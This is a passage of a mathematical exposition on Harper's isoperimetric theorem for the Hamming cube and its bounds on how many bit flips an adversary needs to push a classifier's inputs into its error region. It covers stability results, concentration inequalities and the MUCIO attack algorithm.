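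*Isoperimetric inequalities* leaves the comparison with the initial segment as an exercise. Suppose n = 2k+1 with k ≥ 1. The first half of the list is the ball of strings with at most k ones. Removing x from it doesn't shrink the neighbourhood, because x and everything one flip from x are still within one flip of other members. Adding y, which has k+1 ones, brings in the k strings above it with k+2 ones, so the exceptional set's neighbourhood is larger than the initial segment's by k. A similar count for n = 2k gives an excess of k−1. The initial segment's neighbourhood is no larger in either case, which completes the proof.

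### Two sets that keep their distance

Katona gave a different proof in 1975, and Frankl and Füredi proved an equivalent statement about two sets, A and B, in *A short proof for a theorem of Harper about Hamming-spheres* (1981). If every string in A is at least d flips from every string in B, then there are balls around the all-ones and all-zeros strings, with the same sizes as A and B respectively, that are also at least d flips apart. The balls may have partly filled outer layers. For example, two sets of six 5-bit strings can't be more than three flips apart, because the balls of radius 1 around 00000 and 11111 each have six strings and are three flips apart.

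To apply this version to the attack problem, let A be the error region and B the set of inputs from which r flips can't reach A. The two sets are then at least r+1 flips apart. We can replace them with balls of the same sizes around opposite corners without reducing this distance. The r-neighbourhood of the first ball doesn't meet the second ball, which is as large as B, so it has no more strings than the r-neighbourhood of A.

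To prove this, Frankl and Füredi move both sets step by step towards their corners. If A isn't a ball around the all-ones string, it has a member with fewer ones than some string outside it. B may have a similar pair, with the direction reversed. They take the pair that differs in the fewest positions. If that pair comes from A, the member has ones in a group of positions U and zeros in a larger group V, and the other string has the reverse. They flip these bits in every string in A that has ones throughout U and zeros throughout V, unless the resulting string is already in A. They make the opposite change to the strings in B. The changes only add ones to strings in A and remove them from strings in B, so the process must end. Frankl and Füredi check case by case that the two sets never get closer.

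### The partial-ball formula

The exact minimum depends on how the Kruskal–Katona theorem fills the last layer, which is awkward to calculate. Diochnos and colleagues used a simpler bound that treats the layer as a fraction. Let L_k be the number of n-bit strings with exactly k ones. Any non-empty set smaller than the whole cube has the size of a complete ball of radius k−1 plus a fraction λ of the next layer, with λ at least 0 and less than 1. As a share of the cube, this is

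BSize(k, λ) = (L_0 + L_1 + … + L_(k−1) + λL_k) / 2^n.

By Harper's theorem, the set grows at least as much as an initial segment of the same size. The neighbourhood of that segment includes every string with at most k ones, and every string with k+1 ones that is one flip from any of the segment's λL_k strings in layer k.

Counting edges between the two layers gives a lower bound on the number of those strings. Each string with k ones has n−k zeros, and flipping any of them gives a neighbour in layer k+1. Each string in layer k+1 has k+1 neighbours in layer k. The λL_k strings therefore have λL_k(n−k) edges to layer k+1, and each string there is an endpoint of at most k+1 of these edges. So the λL_k strings have at least λL_k(n−k)/(k+1) = λL_(k+1) neighbours in layer k+1, which means that a fraction λ of one layer reaches at least a fraction λ of the next. This is the local LYM inequality.

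Allowing one flip therefore enlarges the set to a share of at least BSize(k+1, λ). Because initial segments are nested, the minimum neighbourhood size never decreases as the set grows, so the same step applies to the enlarged set. After r flips, the share is at least BSize(k+r, λ). For any classifier and any ground truth with initial error μ = BSize(k, λ), this share is a lower bound on the error-region risk at budget r.

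Using fractions makes the bound slightly less accurate. For example, eight of the sixteen 4-bit strings correspond to k = 2 and λ = 1/2, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 13 strings after one flip, whereas the true minimum is 14. One extra flip is always enough to make up the difference. The initial segment is contained in the ball of radius k, so after r flips it is still within the ball of radius k+r, and the formula's bound for r+1 flips is at least the size of that ball.

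Diochnos and colleagues took a slightly different route. They started from a 1967 result by R. G. Nigmatullin about the inner boundary, which consists of the members of a set that have at least one neighbour outside it. For a complete ball, this is the outermost layer. Nigmatullin's bound is that the inner boundary of a set of size BSize(k, λ) has at least

L_(k−1) + λ(L_k − L_(k−1))

strings. To find out how many strings a flip adds to a set A, they applied this bound to the enlarged set N(A). A string in A can't be in the inner boundary of N(A), because all its neighbours are in N(A). The inner boundary of N(A) therefore consists entirely of newly added strings, and a lower bound on it is a lower bound on the growth. The result is that one flip adds at least L_k + λ(L_(k+1) − L_k) strings, exactly as in the counting argument.

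Harper's theorem also gives concentration of measure. *Metric embeddings of cubes into dense subsets of cubes* (2026) calls this a standard application of the theorem and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the share of strings with many more ones than average. If a set contains at least half of the cube, the share of strings more than r flips away from it is at most exp(−2r²/n).

### Other sets with the smallest neighbourhood

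If a set has the size of a complete ball and the smallest possible neighbourhood, it must be a ball, which Räty treats as well known. The ball can be centred on any string, since flipping the same bits in every string preserves distances.

For other sizes, the best set need not be unique. For example, the 2-bit sets {00, 11} and {00, 10} both grow to the whole square. Removing the centre from a ball of radius at least 1 also leaves a set with the smallest possible neighbourhood for its size, because the strings around the centre still reach everything that the full ball reaches. Bezrukov, in *Some New Solutions of a Discrete Isoperimetric Problem in the Hamming Space*, considers the equivalent problem of maximising the number of members whose neighbours are all in the set, and notes that the solutions for some sizes can differ greatly. Optimal sets can even have several separate components,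 although according to Torosyan's *The number and cardinalities of components of solutions*, one component contains almost all the strings if the set is large enough.

Räty studied a stricter condition, which requires both a set and its complement to grow as slowly as possible. This excludes the ball with a missing centre. Aubrun and Szarek had asked whether the only sets that satisfy it are initial segments and their images under symmetries of the cube. Räty found others. One example is the union of the balls of radius r around 000…0 and 110…0. It has the same size as the union of the balls of radius r around 000…0 and 100…0, which is an initial segment, and the two unions grow by the same amount after any number of flips. Every set that satisfies the condition contains a ball of some radius r and lies within the ball of radius r+2 around the same centre. Räty also proved that a set with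 the smallest possible neighbourhood after one flip has the smallest possible neighbourhood after any number of flips.

### Sets that are almost optimal

Stability theorems describe the shape of error regions that protect a classifier nearly as well as a ball would, meaning sets whose neighbourhoods are close to the minimum size. Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, proved one for sets the size of a complete ball. If the ball has radius R, one flip adds L_(R+1) strings to it. If one flip adds at most (1 + δ/(1000n))·L_(R+1) strings to a set of the same size, for some δ between 0 and 1, then the set differs from some ball in at most δ·L_R·(n−R)/n strings. For a set containing half the cube, this bound is roughly δ/2 of the ball's outer layer.

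The conclusion is precise, but the condition is very strict. With 10,001 bits, the number of strings one flip adds may exceed the minimum by at most about one part in ten million. Apart from the constant 1/1000, the condition can't be relaxed. Suppose n is odd and a set consists of all strings with a majority of ones among their first n−2 bits. One flip adds only a fraction 1/n more strings than the minimum, but the set differs from every ball by at least as many strings as the theorem would allow with δ = 1.

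A set whose growth is within a constant factor of the minimum can differ much more from a ball. For example, the set of 10,001-bit strings with at most 2,500 ones among their first 5,001 bits contains half of the cube, but it disagrees with the ball of the same size around the all-zeros string on about a quarter of all strings. It still grows slowly, reaching 97.7% of the cube after about 71 flips, compared with 100 for the ball. So a classifier's errors can be on the order of √n flips from most inputs without forming anything close to a ball. Keevash and Long distinguish the 99% stability that they prove from 1% stability, which would describe sets within a constant factor of the optimum.

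They also found the exact minimum growth for sets close to a ball. If a set differs from a ball of the same size by swapping D strings, and D isn't too large, the set grows at least as much as the ball would with its last D strings replaced by the next D in the simplicial order. For the 16 five-bit strings in a ball of radius 2, one flip adds 10 strings. After one, two, three or four swaps in this order, it adds 12, 13, 12 and 13. The first swap gives the exceptional set from the compression proof, and the third reduces the neighbourhood by one string.

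For sizes between complete balls, Keevash and Long proved a similar theorem in which the set must be close to one of two kinds of "generalised Hamming ball". Every proof of Harper's theorem they knew of used some form of compression, which discards most of the original set's structure. They made the compressions gradual enough to trace that structure backwards, and ruled out a gradual drift away from a ball at each stage.

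Przykucki and Roberts (2019), in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube*, allow more slack for very small sets. They consider sets of L_k strings, where k is at most about log n/(3 log log n). The minimum number of neighbours is then close to L_(k+1). If a set has at most p·L_k more neighbours than that, nearly all of its strings are exactly k flips from a single string. The number of exceptions is at most a constant times p·k·L_(k−1), provided that p isn't too small and pk³/n is small enough. For sets this small, the excess in Keevash and Long's theorem corresponds to a p of order 1/k. But even for a million bits, the limit on k allows only k = 1, so the theorem covers sets of a million strings out of 2^1,000,000, which are vastly smaller than an error region with a 1% probability.

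Soviet journals published some work on which sets attain the minimum. The references in *On the construction of solutions of a discrete isoperimetric problem* include a 1977 general description of the solutions by Aslanyan and Karakhanyan and a 1984 paper by Bezrukov on all solutions of certain critical sizes. Keevash and Long were not aware of any earlier work on which sets attain the minimum or come close to it.

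### Work from 2026

Harper's theorem gives the exact minimum for every set size, so the bound cannot be improved. Recent papers mostly use it as a standard tool, including *Proving the optimality of the product construction for the intersection–union problem* (2026). Some replace the exact minimum with a simpler formula. *The Mihail-Vazirani conjecture and strong edge-expansion in random 0/1 polytopes* (2026) uses the corollary that a set S containing at most a 1−ε fraction of the cube has at least ε|S|/(10√n) neighbours. When S is half the cube, this bound is about 32 times smaller than the true minimum, but it has the right dependence on n, which is all that proof needs.

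The closest results to a sharpening combine the vertex and edge problems. For each string in a set, count the flips that lead out of the set, raise that number to a power β, and average over the whole cube, counting strings outside the set as zero. As *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the Hamming cube near the critical exponent* (2024) explains, β = 0 gives the share of the cube in the inner boundary, and β = 1 gives the number of edges leaving the set, divided by 2^n. Talagrand had proved that at β = 1/2 the average has a lower bound that doesn't shrink as n grows. This fails for any smaller β, with balls as counterexamples. *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the Hamming cube II* (2026) proves the sharp bound at β = 1/2 with computer assistance.

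It follows that for a set A of at most half the cube, the classical lower bound on the number of outgoing edges can be multiplied by |A| and divided by the size of the inner boundary. If A is exactly half the cube, consider the number of outgoing edges and the size of the inner boundary, each divided by 2^n. The product of these two ratios is at least 1/4. A face attains this bound, with both ratios equal to 1/2. For a ball of this size, the edge ratio grows in proportion to √n, the boundary ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and their product approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. A set of this size with an inner boundary as small as a ball's must therefore have many more outgoing edges than a face.

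## How many bit flips move most inputs into the error region?

By the partial-ball formula, a classifier with initial error μ = BSize(k, λ) has error-region risk at least BSize(k + r, λ) when an adversary can flip up to r bits.

Take n = 10,000 and μ = 1%. Strings with at most 4,883 ones make up 0.99% of the cube, and the missing 0.01% is about 18% of the strings with exactly 4,884 ones. So k = 4,884 and λ ≈ 0.18, and adding r to k gives the minimum risk:

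| Flips allowed | Minimum share of inputs within reach of an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% |
| 116 | 49.7% |
| 117 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 75.0% |
| 200 | 95.3% |
| 233 | 99.0% |

An attacker who can change 117 of the 10,000 bits, about 1.2%, can therefore reach a mistake from at least half of all inputs. The first 50 flips add only about 8 percentage points because the layers just outside a ball of this size contain relatively few strings. The next 100 flips add about 66 points as the ball grows through the middle layers, which contain most of the cube.

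These figures come from adding up binomial coefficients. Diochnos and colleagues also derived two formulas for r, one that holds for every n and a sharper one for large n.

### A formula for every n

The first formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables. It implies that for n fair bits, the probability that the number of ones is at least t below n/2 is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for at least t above n/2. Let μ ≤ 1/2 be the initial error and μ' ≥ 1/2 the risk that the attacker wants to reach.

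1. The strings with at most k ones have a total probability greater than μ, because λ is less than 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2(n/2 − k)²/n) > μ. Rearranging, k is less than √(n ln(1/μ)/2) below n/2.
2. After r flips, the neighbourhood is at least as large as the set of strings with fewer than k + r ones. The share left over is at most the probability of k + r or more ones. If k + r is at least t above n/2, this share is at most exp(−2t²/n), which equals 1 − μ' when t = √(n ln(1/(1−μ'))/2).
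3. The attacker needs enough flips to cover the distance from k up to n/2 and then a further t. The following number, rounded up, is always enough:

r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/(1−μ'))/2)

For a target risk of 50%, the first term is enough, since at least half of all strings have n/2 ones or fewer. For μ = 1%, this term is 1.52√n. Using both terms with μ' = 1/2 would give a looser bound of 2.11√n, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose near the mean.

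### A sharper formula for large n

By the central limit theorem, the binomial distribution is approximately normal for large n, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326.

A ball with probability μ extends to about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2 ones, and a ball with probability μ' extends to about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ')√n/2. Each flip adds one layer, so the number of flips is the difference between the two:

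r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

Going from 1% to 50% takes 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.163√n flips. Going from 1% to 99% takes twice as many. Diochnos and colleagues rounded 1.163 up to 1.17 and then doubled it, so they give 2.34 where the formula gives 2.33. Their table also includes direct calculations for three values of n:

| Attacker's goal, starting from an error of 1% | n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | Limit for large n | Every n |
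|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 50% | ≈ 1.17√n | < 1.17√n | < 1.52√n |
| Risk of 99% | ≈ 2.34√n | < 2.34√n | < 3.04√n |
| A mistake on every input, average number of flips | ≈ 1.17√n | < 1.17√n | < 1.53√n |

The number of flips grows with n, but the share of bits that the attacker has to change shrinks. Starting from an error of 1%, the exact ball sizes give these numbers:

| Number of bits n | Flips for a risk of 50% | Share of bits | Flips for a risk of 99% | Share of bits |
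|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 74 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 117 | 1.2% | 233 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 368 | 0.37% | 736 | 0.74% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,164 | 0.12% | 2,327 | 0.23% |

### Smaller initial errors

A defender might hope to escape by making the classifier more accurate. In the formula for every n, the number of flips grows only with the square root of ln(1/μ), so large gains in accuracy buy little robustness. With n = 10,000, an attacker who wants a risk of 50% needs these budgets:

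| Initial error μ | Flips, from exact ball sizes | Flips, from the formula for every n |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 108 |
| 1% | 117 | 152 |
| 0.1% | 155 | 186 |
| 0.01% | 186 | 215 |
| 1 in a million | 238 | 263 |
| 1 in a billion | 300 | 322 |

Reducing the error 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the number of flips the attacker needs. Each further tenfold reduction adds fewer flips. Going from 10% to 1% adds 52, the next reduction adds 38, and the one after that adds 31.

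The two columns get closer as μ falls. The formula that holds for every n overstates the number of flips by about 30% when μ is 1% and by about 7% when μ is one in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality has the right exponent but leaves out a slowly varying factor, which matters less as the probability shrinks.

The attacker must flip a fixed share of the bits only if the error is exponentially small in n. For example, suppose that flipping 1,000 of 10,000 bits still leaves the risk below 50%. The first term of the formula must then be more than 1,000, so ln(1/μ) is more than 200. The error μ is therefore less than about 10^−86, which is too small for any test to distinguish from zero.

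### The average number of flips

The average distance to the error region equals the sum of 1 − risk over all budgets r, so it is at most the sum of 1 − BSize(k + r, λ). With n = 10,000 and μ = 1%, this bound is about 117 flips.

A formula follows from looking at a ball. Let the error region be all strings with at most j ones. An input with X ones is X − j flips away if X is greater than j, and is already in the region otherwise. If the distance were always X − j, the average would be n/2 − j. But X − j is negative for inputs inside the region with fewer than j ones, where the true distance is zero, so the true average is slightly higher. The correction is small because it comes only from a share μ of the inputs. Diochnos and colleagues bounded it by μ√(n/2) for every n and by μ√(πn/8) in the limit. Their bound for every n with μ ≤ 1/2 is

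average distance ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + μ√(n/2),

which is less than 1.53√n when μ = 1%. The correct bound for large n is

average distance ≤ −Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2 + μ√(πn/8).

This second formula is missing its minus sign in both the NeurIPS version (Corollary 4.7) and the full version (Corollary 4.12) of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues. As printed, it gives a negative distance, about −1.16√n, for an error of 1%. The proof subtracts k from n/2, with k ≈ n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2, which produces the minus sign. The corrected formula gives about 1.16√n, close to the 1.17√n in the example that follows it in both versions.

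An average of 1.17√n flips is enough to make the classifier wrong on every input, but allowing at most that many flips on each input raises the risk to only about 50%. Some inputs are much further than average from the error region. If the region is the ball around the all-zeros string, the all-ones string is more than 5,000 flips from it when n = 10,000.

### A proof without Harper's theorem

McDiarmid's inequality gives a much shorter proof that the distance is of order √n. It applies to any function of n independent variables whose value changes by at most 1 when one variable changes. The probability that such a function is at least t below its average is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for being at least t above it.

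For fair bits, this follows from revealing the bits of x one at a time and updating the expected value of the function after each one. The two possible values of a bit lead to expectations that differ by at most 1, and the current expectation is halfway between them, so each bit moves it by at most 1/2. For the number of ones, every step is exactly 1/2. The function's value therefore satisfies the same tail bound as the number of ones.

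Posobin and Shen (2018) used this inequality in *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* to prove a general fact about distances between sets. Their argument has three steps when applied to the error region.

1. Let D(x) be the smallest number of flips that takes x into the error region. Flipping one bit of x changes D(x) by at most 1, since the attacker can always undo that flip first.
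2. Let m be the average of D. Inside the error region D is 0, which is m below the average. By McDiarmid's inequality, the region's probability μ is at most exp(−2m²/n), and so m ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).
3. If r flips are not enough for an input, its value of D is more than r, and so more than r − m above the average. If r is greater than m, the share of such inputs is at most exp(−2(r − m)²/n). Setting this equal to 1 − μ' and using the bound on m gives the same two-term formula for r as before.

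For the average distance, this argument is slightly better than the bound from Harper's theorem that holds for every n, because it doesn't have the additional term μ√(n/2). With μ = 1%, it gives 1.518√n instead of 1.525√n. It is worse for a risk of 50%, because a bound on the average doesn't guarantee that half of the inputs are within that distance. That guarantee needs both terms, or 2.11√n flips.

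Information theorists call this result the blowing-up lemma. According to Posobin and Shen, Ahlswede, Gács and Körner first proved it using a result of Margulis about the boundaries of sets, and Marton later found a proof based on information theory. Posobin and Shen note that if a set has probability at least 1/n, its r-neighbourhood has probability at least 1 − 1/n once r is about 2√((n/2) ln n). For n = 10,000, if a classifier errs on 0.01% of inputs, at least 99.99% of inputs are within about 430 flips of an error. So even if a classifier's error falls in proportion to 1/n, an adversary can move most inputs into the error region by flipping a share of the bits that tends to zero as n grows.

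The proof requires only that the bits are independent, so it also applies when they aren't uniform. It doesn't use the shape of the error region or the order of the strings.

### Comparing the constants

Several published inequalities bound the size of neighbourhoods in Hamming distance. All of them give a number of bit flips that is a multiple of √n, but the multiples differ by a factor of more than three.

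Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody based their general argument on an inequality of Talagrand. In the version they quote, the probability of a set times the share of inputs more than r flips from it is at most exp(−r²/n). An earlier inequality of McDiarmid's gives the weaker bound exp(−r²/(2n)). Fan's *On McDiarmid's inequality for Hamming distance* (2016) improved this to exp(−r²/n) by first bounding the average distance, as in step 2 above. The two-term formula is never worse than exp(−r²/n), and equals it when μ = 1 − μ'.

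*A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (2025), a paper on statistical hypothesis testing, has a two-term formula with both terms twice as large as those from McDiarmid's inequality. It uses Azuma's inequality, which allows each revealed symbol to move the expectation by up to 1 in either direction, a range of 2. McDiarmid's inequality uses the fact that the expectation's possible values after each symbol is revealed span a range of at most 1.

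Starting from an error of 1%, these are the budgets that each method gives, as multiples of √n and rounded up:

| Method | Risk of 50% | Risk of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Harper's theorem with exact ball sizes, large n | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| Harper's theorem with Hoeffding's inequality | 1.52 | 3.04 |
| McDiarmid's inequality, used twice | 2.11 | 3.04 |
| Talagrand's inequality, applied directly to the error region | 2.31 | 3.04 |
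| Talagrand's inequality in the two-step concentration argument | 2.31 | 4.61 |
| McDiarmid's earlier inequality for sets | 3.26 | 4.30 |
| Azuma's inequality, used twice | 4.22 | 6.07 |

With 10,000 bits, the budget for a risk of 50% ranges from 117 to 422 flips, depending on the method. All the methods prove that robustness is at most of order √n, but a defender who wants to know whether 150 flips are too many needs the bound in the first row.

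### Why a ball attains the bound

The first row can't be improved, because some classifiers meet it exactly. Suppose the correct label of a 10,000-bit string is 1 if it has at least 4,884 ones and 0 otherwise, and a classifier always outputs 1. The classifier's error region is the ball of strings with at most 4,883 ones, which has a probability of 0.99%.

Each flip removes at most one 1, so with r flips the vulnerable inputs are exactly the strings with at most 4,883 + r ones. The risk is 49.6% with 116 flips and 50.4% with 117. The general lower bound gives the same values, so no bound that uses only the size of the error region can be higher. For every number of flips, the ball has the lowest risk of any region of its size, so it also has the largest average distance from an input to the region.

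A slightly misplaced threshold produces an error region that is easier to reach than a ball of the same probability. Suppose that the correct label is 1 for strings with at least 5,000 ones, and that the classifier requires 5,001. It is wrong only on strings with exactly 5,000 ones, about 0.8% of the cube. Inputs on both sides of this layer are close to it, so 34 flips are enough to reach it from half of all inputs, compared with 121 for the ball.

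### Reading the result backwards

The bound also shows how accurate a classifier must be to have any chance of withstanding a given attack. If the risk after r flips is below μ', then for large n the initial error has to be below about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ') − 2r/√n).

Each flip is worth 2/√n standard deviations, or 0.02 when n = 10,000. A budget of 100 flips is therefore worth two standard deviations. To keep the attacked risk below 50%, the initial error must be below Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. To keep it below 1%, the initial error must be below Φ(−2.326 − 2), or about 8 in a million. The same calculation for other budgets gives these limits on the initial error:

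| Flips allowed, out of 10,000 bits | Attacked risk below 50% | Attacked risk below 10% | Attacked risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 1.1% | 0.044% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.052% | 8 in a million |
| 200 | 32 in a million | 6 in 100 million | 1 in 8 billion |

If the attacker can flip a fixed percentage of the bits, longer inputs require a much lower initial error to keep the attacked risk below a given level. For example, if the attacker can flip 1% of the bits, keeping the attacked risk below 50% requires an initial error of at most 26% with 1,000 bits, 2.3% with 10,000 bits, and about 1 in 8 billion with 100,000 bits.

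Even checking that a classifier meets such a requirement can be difficult. To be 95% confident that its error is below 8 in a million, someone would have to test it on nearly 400,000 random strings with known labels and find no mistakes.

Meeting the requirement doesn't make the classifier robust, since the errors also have to form something close to a ball. Suppose a classifier errs on 8 in a million strings, scattered at random over the cube. Each 10,000-bit string has about 50 million strings two flips away, and about 400 of these would be errors. Two flips would then be enough to cause an error on practically every input, although a classifier with the same error rate could withstand 100 if its errors formed a ball.

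## Can an attacker find the right bits in reasonable time?

When n = 10,000 and 1% of all inputs are errors, at least half of all inputs are within 117 flips of an error. Harper's theorem proves that these nearby errors exist but doesn't give a way to find them. There are about 10^275 ways to choose 117 positions out of 10,000, so an attacker can't try them all.

The search is easy if the attacker knows the shape of the error region, for example that the errors are the strings with few ones. It is harder if the attacker doesn't know the shape and can only submit a string and learn whether it is an error.

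### Why random flips usually fail

Suppose the error region is the set of strings with at most 4,883 ones, the attacker doesn't know this, and the input has 5,000 ones. If the attacker flips 117 random positions, the result is an error only if all 117 held ones, which has probability about 3 in 10^36. Random flips mostly cancel out, so r of them typically change the number of ones by only about √r, but the attacker needs a change on the order of √n. Even with 1,000 random flips, the chance of an error is only about 1 in 20,000. A new random string has a 1% chance of being an error, but it typically differs from the input in about 5,000 positions.

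*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses a similar set, the strings with a below-average number of ones, to show that random sampling near the input fails. It also describes a method that works and improves on an attack from the year before.

### The first polynomial-time attack

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave a polynomial-time attack for all product distributions, including the uniform one. They adapted it from work by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz on coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties send messages to produce a random bit and an attacker corrupts a few parties to control the result. In the classifier version, each position in the string replaces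 a party, and the result is whether the classifier gets the final string wrong.

The attacker goes through the string from left to right, settling one bit at a time. At each step, let p be the probability that the string ends up in the error region if the settled bits stay fixed and the rest are filled in at random. The attacker estimates p by generating many random completions and finding the fraction that are errors. At the start p is the initial error μ, and at the end it is either 0 or 1.

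The attacker fixes a threshold τ. If one value of the next bit would raise p by at least τ, or if the input's own bit would lower p by at least τ, the attacker sets the bit to the value that gives the higher p. Otherwise the attacker leaves the bit unchanged.

The bits that the attacker leaves alone move p up and down by less than τ, with no downward trend. By Azuma's inequality, the probability that they use up the whole initial chance μ is at most exp(−μ²/(2nτ²)). The other bits push p upwards, and because p can't exceed 1, the average number of changes is at most 1/τ. To succeed on most inputs, the attacker needs τ to be somewhat smaller than μ/√n, so the number of changes is on the order of √n/μ. Allowing for estimation errors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the average number of changes needed for a risk of μ' is

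(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1−μ'))).

This is of order √n if μ is constant, but the factor of 1/μ makes it much weaker than the bound from Harper's theorem. For raising the risk from 1% to 99%, the formula gives more than n flips unless n is above about 212,000. With a million bits it gives about 460,000 flips, compared with 2,327 from Harper's theorem. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could guarantee that an attacker pushes the risk toward 1 by changing a vanishing share of the bits only if μ shrinks more slowly than (log n)/√n. They left open whether an efficient attack exists for more accurate classifiers.

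### The MUCIO algorithm

Etesami and colleagues answered this question with an algorithm called MUCIO, short for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer". It needs five things:

- the string x to change
- a lower bound μ on the probability of the target set, which here is the error region
- a permitted failure probability δ
- a test that reports whether a given string is in the target set
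- a sampler that produces random inputs.

The earlier attack has trouble with small chances. If p is 1% and τ is 2%, the rule allows a bit that lowers p to zero, after which the attack can't succeed. Making τ much smaller avoids this but requires many more changes. MUCIO instead looks at the ratio between the new chance and the old one. For a chosen λ > 0, it settles each bit as follows:

1. If the better value would raise the chance to at least e^λ · p, use that value.
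2. Otherwise, if the input's own bit would lower the chance to e^(−λ) · p or less, use the better value.
3. Otherwise, keep the input's bit.

For fair bits, p is the average of the two possible new chances, so one is as far above p as the other is below it. With exact chances, the three rules then reduce to one: flip the bit if keeping it would lower the chance to e^(−λ) · p or less. No step can reduce a positive chance to zero, so the chance must end at 1, and the final string is always in the target set.

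For example, take n = 4, let the target be the strings with at least three ones, and let the input be 0100. Five of the 16 strings are in the target, so the initial chance μ is 5/16. The bound on the average number of changes is smallest when λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), which is about 0.76. The algorithm therefore flips a bit if keeping it would reduce the chance to 47% or less of its current value.

| Position | Input bit | Current chance | Chance if 0 | Chance if 1 | Share of the chance left if kept | Decision |
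|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 40% | Change to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 150% | Keep 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 67% | Keep 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0% | Change to 1 |

The result is 1101. The input has a single one and the target needs three, so two flips is the minimum. The earlier rule with a threshold of τ = 0.3 would fail on this input. It would keep the first and third bits, because the chance falls by only 3/16 and 1/4 respectively, and the chance would then be zero.

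Over all 16 inputs, MUCIO makes 18 changes, one more than the minimum. The extra change is to 0111, which is already in the target. The algorithm decides whether to change the first bit without looking at the later ones, so it changes the string to 1111. An attacker could avoid this by first testing whether the input is in the target.

### Why it makes few changes

The proof tracks ln p, the logarithm of the chance, as it rises from ln μ to 0. For fair bits, the new chance is either p(1+s) or p(1−s).

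1. If the algorithm would keep either value, s is less than λ. The two values are equally likely, so the average change in ln p is ½ ln(1−s²), a loss of about s²/2. Over n positions, the total loss is at most about nλ²/2.
2. If the algorithm insists on the better value, ln p rises by ln(1+s), which is at least about λ. Half of the time the input already has that value and no flip is needed, so ln p rises by about 2λ on average for every flip made.
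3. The gains minus the losses must equal ln(1/μ), so 2λ · (average number of flips) − nλ²/2 is at most about ln(1/μ). With λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), the average number of flips is at most about √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

This matches the bound that McDiarmid's inequality gives on the average distance to the error region. So for uniform bits, an algorithm that knows the exact probabilities needs hardly more flips than that existence proof guarantees. With n = 10,000 and μ = 1%, the bound is about 154 flips, including the small terms, compared with 117 from Harper's theorem.

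Etesami and colleagues proved their bounds for every product distribution, including those where the input rarely holds the better value. This generality loses the factor of two in step 2, so their bound on the average number of flips is √(2n ln(1/μ)), or 303 in the example.

An attacker with a fixed budget also needs to know how often the number of changes goes far above its average. Let K be the number of changes so far. Etesami and colleagues' argument amounts to showing that the average of e^(λK)/p grows by a factor of at most e^(λ²) at each position. This quantity starts at 1/μ, and at the end p = 1, so the average of e^(λK) is at most e^(nλ²)/μ. The probability of k or more changes is therefore at most e^(nλ² − kλ)/μ. Choosing λ = k/(2n) makes this exp(−k²/(4n))/μ, which equals δ when

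k = 2√(n ln(1/(μδ))).

This budget is O(√(n ln(1/(μδ)))), as in the paper's main theorem, which is the best possible up to a constant. The parameters at the end of the proof give a larger budget, with the logarithms of 1/μ and 1/δ multiplied, but the tail bound supports the smaller one. For n = 10,000 and μ = δ = 1%, k is about 607. Allowing for the positions where a fair bit already has the better value reduces this to a little over 300, while Harper's theorem guarantees an error within 233 flips for 99% of inputs.

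### Running time

The version described so far uses exact chances, which would require testing every completion. MUCIO estimates them from random completions. Estimating a chance p to a given relative accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p, so the algorithm aborts if p falls too low. Etesami and colleagues showed that p rarely falls that low, because each kept bit changes ln p by at most λ and lowers it by at most about λ²/2 on average. Aborting in those cases keeps the running time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ.

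The number of flips grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ, but the running time grows with 1/μ itself. An attacker who knows nothing about the error region can't avoid some dependence of this kind, because finding a single error takes about 1/μ random strings. If a classifier on 10,000 bits had an initial error of 10^−30, at least half of the inputs would be within 588 flips of an error, but an attacker who relied on random sampling would need about 10^30 samples to find one.

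A polynomial-time attack can still be impractical. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody bound the running time of their attack on n bits by a constant times n^12/(μ(1−μ'))^5, where the attack raises the probability of reaching the target set from μ to μ'. For 10,000 bits and a rise from 1% to 99%, this is 10^68 steps before multiplying by the constant. The parameters in the proof for MUCIO require more than 10^33 random completions per estimate when μ = δ = 1%.

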